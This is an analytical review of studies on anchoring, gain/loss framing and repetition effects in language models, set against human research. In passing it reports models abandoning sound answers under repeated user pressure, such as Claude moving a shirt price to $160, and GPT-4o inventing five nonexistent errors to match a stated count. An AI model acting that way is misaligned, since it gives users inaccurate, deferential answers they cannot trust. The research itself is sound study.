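*ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou, was an early test of this on retrieved passages. They collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, each with a passage containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage, with changes ranging from slight to absurd. The six models, including GPT-4o, replaced a correct answer with the passage's wrong one more than 60% of the time. The models did so less often when they had been more confident in their own answer, and when the altered answer was further from the truth.

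The 60% figure is less bad than it sounds. A model's confidence alone doesn't show which of its answers are correct, and a retrieved passage is usually more reliable than the model's memory. Following passages can therefore be the right policy on ordinary questions, even if it does badly on a test where the experimenters have falsified the passages.

Confidence also reduces shifts toward numbers that should get no weight at any level of certainty, such as Owusu and Feldman's slot-machine number. Bose's model passes the confidence test too, since it relied on anchors mainly for quantities it had no way to determine.

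In the T-shirt experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef tried to reduce the models' confidence by making the brief less informative. In one version, they replaced exact figures with ranges, so the launch cost became $9–15 instead of $12. In another, they removed the target margin and the cost of acquiring a customer. A model with less other information should rely more on a suggested price, but the influence of the suggestions stayed largely the same. The models may have failed to adjust, or the competitors' prices, which the second version left unchanged, may have been enough to keep them confident about the right range.

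In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked models, in separate conversations, how likely two hypotheses were before some evidence, how likely the evidence was under each, and how likely the hypotheses were afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, the final odds should equal the initial odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Among models without instruction tuning, larger ones came closer to this. The test only checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, and they could all be wrong.

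### Do implausible numbers count for less?

Cohen and Hage-Youssef's suggested prices ran from $10, less than the shirt costs to make, to $1,000. The table shows each average shift and a rough weight, which is the shift divided by the distance from the model's unprompted average to the suggestion. The table omits the middle suggestion because it matched each model's usual price. Where a row has two prices, the first is Claude's and the second is GPT's.

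| Suggested price | Claude's shift | Claude's weight | GPT's shift | GPT's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 0.02 | −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | 0.13 | −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 0.46 | −$4.51 | 0.45 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 0.45 | +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 0.15 | +$17.76 | 0.54 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 0.05 | +$12.74 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0.00 | +$5.55 | 0.01 |

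Both models pass the test. They give the most weight to figures near their own price and less to figures further away in either direction. As the figure rises, the upward shift grows and then shrinks, as it should when a judge suspects that an extreme figure is worthless. Claude discounts extreme figures very well, and $1,000 has almost no effect on its price.

Implausible prices influence GPT more. It gave a $1,000 suggestion a weight of only 0.01, but that adds $5.55 to a $57 shirt, or almost 10%. It also gave a suggestion about 20% above its usual price nearly twice the weight of one about 20% below. These results cover one product and two small models. The researchers dropped a third, Gemini 3 Flash, because its answers were so unstable. Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the effect confirmation bias, but at the plausible prices much of it could be a reasonable response to advice.

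A model that discounts implausible figures can still be misled by a plausible false one. It will give more weight to a supplier who inflates a market price by 15% than to one who inflates it tenfold. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) studies a more deliberate version, in which evidence is fabricated to be hard for a model to refute.

### Does it matter when the number arrives?

The averaging formula extends to several documents, with each figure weighted by its precision. The order of the documents doesn't change the result. Two copies of one source should count only once, because their errors are identical.

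Search agents don't behave this way. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares pages of search results that contain the same documents but swap the positions of one that supports the right answer and one that supports a wrong answer. In nine of ten models, the swap detectably changed which answer the agents adopted, with effects of 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received all five documents in full at the start, only one showed a detectable order effect. The agents may therefore weigh evidence reasonably once they have it, but decide what to open or when to stop based on what came first. The two set-ups gave the models different amounts of evidence, so the comparison can't settle whether that is the reason.

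The timing of the suggestion had an even larger effect on the price of the T-shirt. In a separate set of conversations, Claude recommended a price first, and then the user asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and relayed somebody's suggestion. Claude adopted a suggested price of exactly $52 23% of the time when it saw the suggestion before answering, and 99.6% of the time when it saw it afterwards. In one conversation, it raised its price from $48 to $160 after the user relayed an intern's suggestion, and explained that the shirt belonged in the luxury tier.

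Repeating the suggestion in firmer words moved Claude further, though the later messages contained no new evidence. When the suggested price was $160, Claude adopted it 12.6% of the time after one challenge and 83.4% after up to five. GPT never adopted $160, and it adopted the more plausible prices less often than Claude did. A user who questions an answer applies pressure that a web page usually doesn't, so the effect may be deference to the user more than anchoring. But an agent that answers, searches again and finds a conflicting figure is in a similar position.

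### Earlier scores, error counts and opening offers

Companies increasingly use language models to grade text, including text that other models wrote. If a draft fails and comes back revised, the model judging it may still have the earlier score in its context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how that score affects the new grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The judge saw the text alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note giving the attempt number and a prior score. The prior scores were random numbers below 4, though the judge was not told this. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations.

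The full record lowered ratings in seven of the eight models. Ratings fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a separate test on company data with human labels, a record containing a wrong label flipped about 10% of correct judgments toward that label.

The judge had no way to know that the prior score was random, and a real one would have been some evidence. If a text deserved a 4, the average prior score would be about two points lower, so Claude's drop corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.35 on the prior score and GPT-4.1's to 0.2. Those weights would be modest if the prior score were a second opinion on the same text, but it belonged to an earlier draft, and the judge could read the new one.

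The models also may not have been averaging at all. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities behind some of the scores. These changed a lot when the record was included, but varied little with the prior score in it. The pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. If the judge had been weighing the score as evidence, a 1 should have lowered the rating more than a 3.5. The model may instead have been reacting to the information that the text had failed before. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the full record added both an attempt number and a score. Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a high score would raise ratings.

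A wrong number can also improve an answer. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the errors in short passages and gave them an error count that was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high count than with the low one, a difference of four in the count they were given. The number of errors the two Gemini models reported barely changed.

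Without a count, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average. With a count that was two too high, it reported exactly two too many. The false count made its total more accurate but did not make it better at finding the actual errors. GPT-4o, given a count of six for a passage with four errors, reached six by giving the one valid correction it had also found without a count and inventing five others. Yang points out that the models may have been following an instruction, since the prompt stated the count as a fact and told them to find that many errors.

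In price negotiations, the person who supplies the number wants it to influence the other side. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, instructed seller agents to use anchoring and found that it influenced the models much as it influences people. Reasoning models were less susceptible. A buyer shouldn't ignore an opening offer, because it carries some information about what the seller will accept, but the offer is predictably too high. A sensible buyer would therefore lower the figure before averaging it with their own valuation. The simple formula leaves out this correction.

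### People take too little advice

Psychologists have measured the same weight directly in people. In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise their own. If both people are equally well informed and err independently, the best weight on the other person's estimate is 0.5. People usually give it a weight of about 0.3.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people discounted advice more when they knew more about the subject and when the advice was further from their own opinion. So people adjust in the right direction for their own confidence and for how implausible the advice seems, but they still give advice too little weight overall. Taking advice made them more accurate, but less so than the best weighting would have.

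This seems to conflict with the anchoring experiments, where a wheel of fortune moved people's estimates too much. Their index was 0.36, so they gave a random number about as much weight as people usually give advice from an equally informed person. One difference is that people in advice experiments have already committed to an estimate, whereas people in anchoring experiments see the number before they form one. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, moving partway toward a price it saw beforehand and giving up its own price almost every time when challenged afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), whose work Cohen and Hage-Youssef discuss, found that other models were overconfident in their first answers but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

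An average weight of 0.3 can come from a mix of people who keep their own estimate and people who switch entirely to the other person's. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) found that both responses are common, and that most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged the two estimates. Claude did something similar with the more extreme prices. After a challenge, it mostly gave either the exact price suggested or one within $2 of its original.

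## Does gain or loss wording change models' choices as it changes people's?

Moving toward a suggested price is sometimes right, because the price can be evidence. Gain and loss wording seems simpler. If 600 people are in danger, saving 200 and letting 400 die are the same outcome, so a choice that changes with the wording seems inconsistent. People's choices often change this way, and so do those of many language models. It is less clear whether the strongest current models' choices do, partly because the best-known evidence that reasoning models are immune comes from a test of something else.

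### The 600-lives problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, a framing gap of 50 percentage points.

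Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The wording sets the reference point. According to the LibreTexts chapter *Framing*, describing outcomes as lives saved implies a starting point of 600 deaths, so every survivor counts as a gain.

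Some arithmetic shows why this reverses the choice. Suppose the subjective value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of people. Saving 200 for certain is then worth √200, or 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so the certain option has the higher value. If the starting point is instead no deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400, or −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and distorts probabilities, but the choice reverses without either assumption.

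Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) distinguished three types of framing. The 600-lives problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Attribute framing describes a property of something in positive or negative terms, such as calling mince 80% lean or 20% fat. Goal framing describes the consequences of acting or failing to act, such as what people gain from a screening test or lose by skipping it. Which goal framing works better depends on the subject. *CogBias* (2026) cites work by Rothman and Salovey in which gain wording promoted prevention and loss wording promoted detection.

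Most later experiments found smaller framing effects than the original. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers found an average difference of about 0.31 standard deviations, though the size depended heavily on task design. In 2018, Steiger and Kühberger reanalysed that evidence with a method that corrects for selective publication and got a higher estimate of 0.52. The first Many Labs project found an effect of about 0.6 for the 600-lives problem, roughly half the original. Framing effects in people therefore replicate, but they are on average weaker than anchoring effects.

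### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that two wordings can state the same facts and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. They called this information leakage. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so someone who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was. An official who says that a program will save 200 people probably favours it. If listeners pick up on this, part of the framing effect is a sensible response to a hint about the speaker's opinion.

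The argument applies to retrieved documents too, since their writers also chose the wording. But wording is informative only if the writer would have chosen differently had the facts been worse. A fund's marketing page will give the share of clients who stayed rather than the share who left, whether the fund is good or bad, so an assistant should infer almost nothing from the positive wording. The same wording from an independent auditor might be weak evidence that the fund is good.

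### Six models and seven information cards

Binz and Schulz (2023) found framing effects in GPT-3 using short classic problems. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let models look things up before choosing. They collected 11,519 choices from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

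The four scenarios involved 600 people in a disease outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of municipal equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. In each, the safe option kept a third for certain, and the risky option kept everything or nothing. The chance of keeping everything was one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and somewhere between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

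The model received the scenario and the names of seven cards: cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected. It could choose up to two, three or four cards, depending on the condition. It then received one line about each option from each chosen card and answered A or B. In a fourth condition, it answered immediately, with no cards. Each run was a new conversation, and the researchers shuffled the order of the cards and the position of the safe option.

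This resembles how a search agent picks which results to open before making a choice the user has already worded. Most earlier framing tests gave the model only a fixed paragraph.

The table gives the framing gap in percentage points, based on 120 runs per wording in each cell. The last column shows how often the model chose the safe option under loss wording.

| Model | Gap, 0 cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards | Safe choices under loss wording, 0 and 4 cards |
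|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 38%, 96% |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 59%, 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 28%, 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 70%, 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 | 5%, 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 | 23%, 34% |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, and four had larger gaps than the 1981 participants. All six gaps were smaller with two cards. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand decided to count a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard.

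The gap then grew again for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini as the limit rose from two cards to four. Qwen3's gap grew by 8 points, but the interval was roughly 2 to 15, so the increase may be slight. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew by 30 points and was larger with four cards than with none.

One possible explanation is which cards the models opened. Only the benefits card favours the gamble. When the limit rose from two cards to four, the share of runs in which GPT-4o-mini opened that card rose from 41% to 86%, and Qwen3's share rose from 20% to 61%. But GPT-4.1's share rose from 12% to 82% and its gap still fell, so the card can't be the whole explanation.

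### Did reading the cards weaken the framing?

The drop from no cards to two cards has at least three explanations besides a weaker framing effect. One is that the format also changed. Without cards the model answered in a single turn, and with cards it first named some of them and then answered in a second turn. The study had no condition with two irrelevant cards, which would have separated the effect of the format from the effect of the cards' content.

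The cards also favoured the safe option, because most showed the gamble as later, more expensive or riskier to more people. Without cards, models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording. A general push toward the safe option could therefore only show up under loss wording, where it would narrow the gap between the two wordings.

The gap in percentage points can shrink even when the wording has the same effect on the odds. Suppose loss wording always divides the odds of a safe choice by eight. A model that would otherwise choose safely 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) drops to 53%, a gap of 37 points. If the cards have already raised it to 99%, it drops only to 92.5%, a gap of 6.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this pattern almost exactly. In Chandramouli and Gernand's regression, loss wording divided its odds by about eight both with no cards and with four,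 although the gap fell from 27 points to 7.

Finally, the benefits card described what an option would keep and the worst-case card described what it would lose, so a model that opened both saw the gain and loss wordings. When the limit was three or four cards, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. Opening more cards may remedy the framing effect, but the remedy would come from the second wording, not the extra information.

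Much of the remaining gap in the stronger models came from the loss version of the outbreak scenario, where the safe option was "400 people will die for certain". With cards available, GPT-4.1 chose that option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, whereas both chose the safe option in at least 96% of runs in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, their gaps with cards were 3 points or less. The models may have recognised the textbook problem from their training data, or reacted to the mention of deaths. The two versions also differ slightly in content, because the gain version omits what happens to the other 400 people.

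Even when the researchers paraphrased the scenarios without changing the frame, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points between versions, depending on the model. How they combined the results also mattered. In a second analysis, which included the paraphrases and so gave less weight to the outbreak's loss version, GPT-4.1 passed the 10-point test with two or more cards and GPT-4o with three or more.

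The study is also limited as evidence about retrieval because the frame was in the question and the cards were identical under both wordings. It therefore tests whether reading the cards weakens a frame that the user has supplied. In retrieval, the user more often asks a neutral question and a web page describes the options in a flattering or alarming way. The cards also had only one line per option, came from one trustworthy source and never contradicted one another.

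### The students who read the same cards

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards, one at a time. When they opened at most one card before deciding, students chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of just over 19 points. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, and neither differed detectably from zero.

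The study's design doesn't allow us to conclude that reading protects people from framing. Every student saw the two gain scenarios first and the two loss scenarios last, and each topic had only one wording. The outbreak was always described as a gain and the wildfire always as a loss, so the topic or the order could have caused the difference. Students also opened fewer cards as they went on. They read all four in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions, which suggests some were getting tired or bored. Two tests of whether the gap shrank with more cards gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.06, which would be weak evidence even without these problems.

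Across all 792 decisions, the students' gap is about 11 points, smaller than every model's gap without cards. The comparison is rough for the same reasons. In an earlier experiment that the two researchers cite, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger tracked which facts people looked up in the 600-lives problem and found that the wording changed people's choices but not what they searched for.

### Advice about treatments, investments and settlements

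Most users ask an assistant whether to do something, not which of two disease programs to choose. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 questions of this kind about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The researchers used four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, and asked seven models to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

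The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of the matched sets. It rarely switched directly between yes and no (0.6%), and in 98% of the changes one of the two answers was "uncertain". The most common change from gain to loss wording was from uncertain to no, followed by yes to uncertain. These two patterns make up 92% of the changes, so when the wording changed the advice, loss wording nearly always made it more negative.

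A researcher who counted only reversals from yes to no would have found almost no framing effect. But the difference between "no" and "it depends" could easily determine whether a user accepts a settlement.

GPT-4o-mini changed its advice in 63% of sets, while the other six models ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL to 33% for GPT-5, averaging about 27%. These changes were more frequent than ordinary variation would produce. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational questions, answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for answers to the same wording.

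The models also rated the action as riskier under loss wording, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The difference was largest, at 0.54 points, when the chance of success was 20%, and was only 0.11 points when the chance was 80%. Human raters who didn't know which wording the model had read also judged that replies to loss-worded questions presented more risk and pushed the user harder toward a decision.

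Information leakage is a stronger objection here than in the card study. Someone who asks a friend about a treatment and mentions only the 40% chance that it won't work sounds reluctant, and a good adviser might take that into account. The questions also include little about what the user values or how bad failure would be, so a cautious answer is often defensible under either wording. Zhang and colleagues also note that consistent advice can still be bad.

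Two remedies, tested on 32 of the scenarios, lowered the rate of changed advice from 34.2%. An instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing lowered it to 22.8%. Rewriting the probability in a standard form that stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure lowered it to 6.7%.

The second result is not very surprising, because the gain and loss versions both turn into the same standard sentence. The model receives the same question twice, so its answers should differ only as much as repeated answers to one question do, and the 6.7% is close to the 7.1% from ordinary repetition. The remedy is therefore dependable wherever software can find and rewrite the probability. That is easy in a template, but it would be harder in a ten-page prospectus where success rates are scattered through the text, which the experiment didn't test.

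The CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) found much the same ranking of remedies for investment judgments. Nine OpenAI models each received 900 prompts about ten situations. The study tested attribute framing. One test described the same client figures as 77% retention or 23% churn, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores*. The effects were strongest for retention and drawdown (how far an investment has fallen from its peak). Presenting both the positive and negative versions reduced the effect most, while defining framing bias in the prompt did little. Using a separate model to screen and rewrite prompts helped in most tests, although the results varied with the scenario and the amount of reasoning.

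These figures resemble the contents of real retrieved documents more closely than anything else in the framing studies. A company's annual report will report 77% retention, while a short seller's note will describe the same result as 23% churn. An assistant that retrieves only one of these documents gets only one wording.

### Are reasoning models immune?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always took the option with the higher average payoff, and gain or loss framing barely affected them. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were highly sensitive to framing and to which option came first. People were less sensitive to framing than the conversational models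 were.

Pairs of open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference between conversational and reasoning models, as Ge and colleagues conclude. The standard version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. The Olmo 3 family showed the same split.

But their loss frame changes the outcomes, not just the wording. One gain question offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. The loss version replaces both gains with losses of the same size, so somebody can choose differently in the two versions without contradicting themselves.

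A perfect consistency score requires switching between the gamble and the certain amount when the gain becomes a loss. The gamble averages $4,000, which is better than a certain $3,500 as a gain but worse as a loss, so a person who follows the averages gambles on the gain and accepts the certain loss. A person who behaves exactly as prospect theory predicts does the opposite, taking the certain gain and gambling to avoid the certain loss, and would also get a perfect score. The finding that people are less sensitive than conversational models is therefore weak evidence about the 600-lives problem.

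The reasoning models' results are easier to interpret because these models also chose the option with the higher average outcome on nearly every question, which shows they can calculate which gamble is better. In the 600-lives problem, both programs save 200 people on average, so something else, possibly the wording, has to determine the choice. Chandramouli and Gernand excluded reasoning models, citing the result by Ge and colleagues, so neither study tested a reasoning model on the classic problem.

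In the advice study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues had placed among the insensitive models, changed its recommendation with the wording in 32.6% of sets, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4%. Gemini's rate was lower, at 14.1%, in the smaller conversational follow-up.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments from psychology and economics on several families of models. Advanced large models were often rational on questions about beliefs, where statistics can settle the answer. But on questions about preferences, models responded more like people as they became larger or more advanced.

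The results suggest that reasoning reduces the effect of wording when a model can calculate the answer, such as which gamble pays more on average. A model can't calculate whether a stranger should risk $8,000 on a friend's startup, so the wording can still influence its choice. The anchoring results split in a similar way, between factual questions and managerial ones with no correct answer.

Ge and colleagues also varied how a model learned the odds, which matters for documents that report a track record instead of a probability. In some questions the model read "70% chance of $100, 30% chance of $0", and in others it read a list of 20 or 100 past payouts. The lists greatly changed the choices of the conversational models and several smaller reasoning models, but only slightly changed those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Some change is reasonable, because a list can give slightly different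 evidence from the stated odds. In the researchers' example, 15 of the 20 listed payouts are $100, which is 75% rather than 70%.

None of these studies tested the models people were using at the end of 2026. The card study's models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest in the advice study is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which changed its recommendation in 23% of sets. Newer models probably do well on gambles with a calculable best option. For open-ended advice, there is no good evidence yet that the effect has gone. A developer can check for it by asking the same question in gain and loss wording.

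## Does repetition alone make a model rate something as better or truer?

Repeating a sentence adds no new information, yet people tend to rate it as truer the second time, and they often prefer words or pictures they have seen before. Some small language models also give repeated statements higher ratings, while others don't. There is much less evidence on whether repeated mentions in search results make a model favour a product or a name.

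### What repetition does to people

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. He showed them invented "Turkish" adjectives, each for about two seconds at a time. Some words appeared once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Participants then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and also rated two words they had never seen.

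The more often a word had appeared, the more favourable the guesses were. Zajonc rotated the words across the frequencies, so a few pleasant-sounding words couldn't explain the result. All 12 words got higher ratings when people had seen them at least five times than when they had seen them no more than twice. The effect also occurred with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at.

Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, a moderate effect. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues fitted curves to the results of 81 articles and found that, with repeated exposure, liking rises and then falls for things people see, but not for things they hear. According to *Headlines win elections*, experiments reliably find the effect at about ten showings, and for some kinds of item it reverses at 30 or more. *When twice is better than once* found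 that liking rose only when other items came between the repetitions.

How often an item appears may matter less than how often it appears relative to other items. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that people like frequent items because they stand out. In older experiments, people who had seen a Chinese character nine times gave it an average rating of 0.77 on a scale from −3 to 3 if other characters had appeared three times, but 0.20 if others had appeared 81 times. When Mrkva and Van Boven varied relative and absolute exposure separately, relative exposure increased liking and absolute exposure had no significant effect.

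Research on whether repetition makes statements seem truer began with Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), who had students judge 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false statements: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Students rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not they were true.

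Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, less than half the average effect of anchoring. The effect was 0.42 when people first encountered the statements during an unrelated task, but only 0.10 when they had to judge each statement's truth during that first encounter. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect, to −0.18.

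Unlike liking, belief doesn't seem to fall after many repetitions. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people saw a statement, the truer they rated it.

### Fluency, and why one rating scale isn't enough

The usual explanation for both effects is fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. Hassan and Barber point out that easy processing and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Repetition makes a statement easier to process without making it more likely to be true. In the same way, people may like a familiar name because it is easy to read and remember.

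If familiarity makes everything about a statement seem better, repetition should raise all of its ratings, including truth. An experimenter can check by also collecting ratings unrelated to truth. An effect specific to truth should appear mainly in the truth ratings.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants generated with GPT-3. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Participants rated some of them for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful), then rated a second set that included some of the same statements.

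People and GPT-3 both rated a statement as truer when they had already rated it for something other than truth. For a statement that would otherwise have scored in the middle of the six-point scale, the increase was 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. None of the other three ratings rose. The effect on truth disappeared in both people and GPT-3 when the first rating was also about truth.

That last similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second GPT-3 prompt listed the ratings from the first, so the model could have copied its earlier truth rating. GPT-3 was also poor at rating truth, and gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible average truth rating.

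### The social-media simulation

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models on the same 100 statements. They instructed each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four tweets. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 tweets appeared once each. The model could comment on a tweet, reshare it or ignore it. In the same context, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

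The researchers varied the surrounding tweets and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how many points higher the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

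Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They call Qwen's pattern mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano showed no detectable change in its truth or importance ratings, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

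Gemma and Qwen differ less than those labels suggest. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, and its pattern counts as general only because its importance ratings rose even more. Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point, whereas only truth ratings rose among Griffin's human participants. Rating a repeated statement as more important may even be reasonable, because people probably care about a statement that appears in every feed.

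"Mere exposure" also describes these results only loosely, because none of the four scales measures how much the model likes the statement.

The model's comments and reshares also stayed in the context, so if it had reshared a claim several times, consistency with its own posts may have led it to rate the claim as true. The experiment compared statements that had appeared five times with statements that had never appeared, and included none that had appeared exactly once, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing a statement at all.

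The surrounding tweets and the choice of statement each accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings. Repetition, rating scale and model together explained only 6%. Running the same feed again gave practically identical ratings, so the 336,000 ratings provide much less evidence than 336,000 independent ratings would. All four models are small, and the study doesn't show whether larger ones behave like Gemma or like GPT-5-nano.

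### How often something appears in the training data

A name may also have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data before anyone asks the model a question. Researchers usually can't count those appearances because developers keep the data private. OLMo is an exception because its models and training data are public.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens for mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then asked two OLMo models which name in each of many pairs was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking.

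The larger model's popularity ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the names appeared in its training data, while Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.76 with the same counts. Among the rarest names, the correlations were 0.31 for the model and 0.10 for page views. The model's ranking follows its training data closely, as expected, since the model has little other information about popularity. But these figures don't show whether the ranking is closer to the training counts than to page views, because neither figure compares the ranking with page views.

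How often people write about a singer is good evidence of the singer's fame, so a model can sensibly use it to judge popularity. The model would show a mere-exposure effect only if it rated the singer as better, and not just more popular, because the name was common.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. A reward model scores answers by how much it predicts people will prefer them, and developers use the scores to train assistants. The researchers had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also asked for the best and the worst thing.

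More common words got significantly higher scores in eight of the ten models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". But pleasant words are also more common in English, as Zajonc noticed in 1968, when students preferred the more frequent word in 126 of 154 pairs of opposites. Once Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

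Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect and suggest that the reward models inherit a preference for common words from the language models they are built on. But liking does not fit the result for "worst" well, because a high score there means that a word is a good answer to a question about the worst thing, not that the thing is good. Common words may score higher because they make more natural answers.

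Both studies are correlational, and Zajonc described the problem with such evidence. People may like roses because there are many of them, or grow many because they like them. To find out which is the cause in a model, someone would have to train copies of it on data in which invented names appear at different, randomly chosen frequencies.

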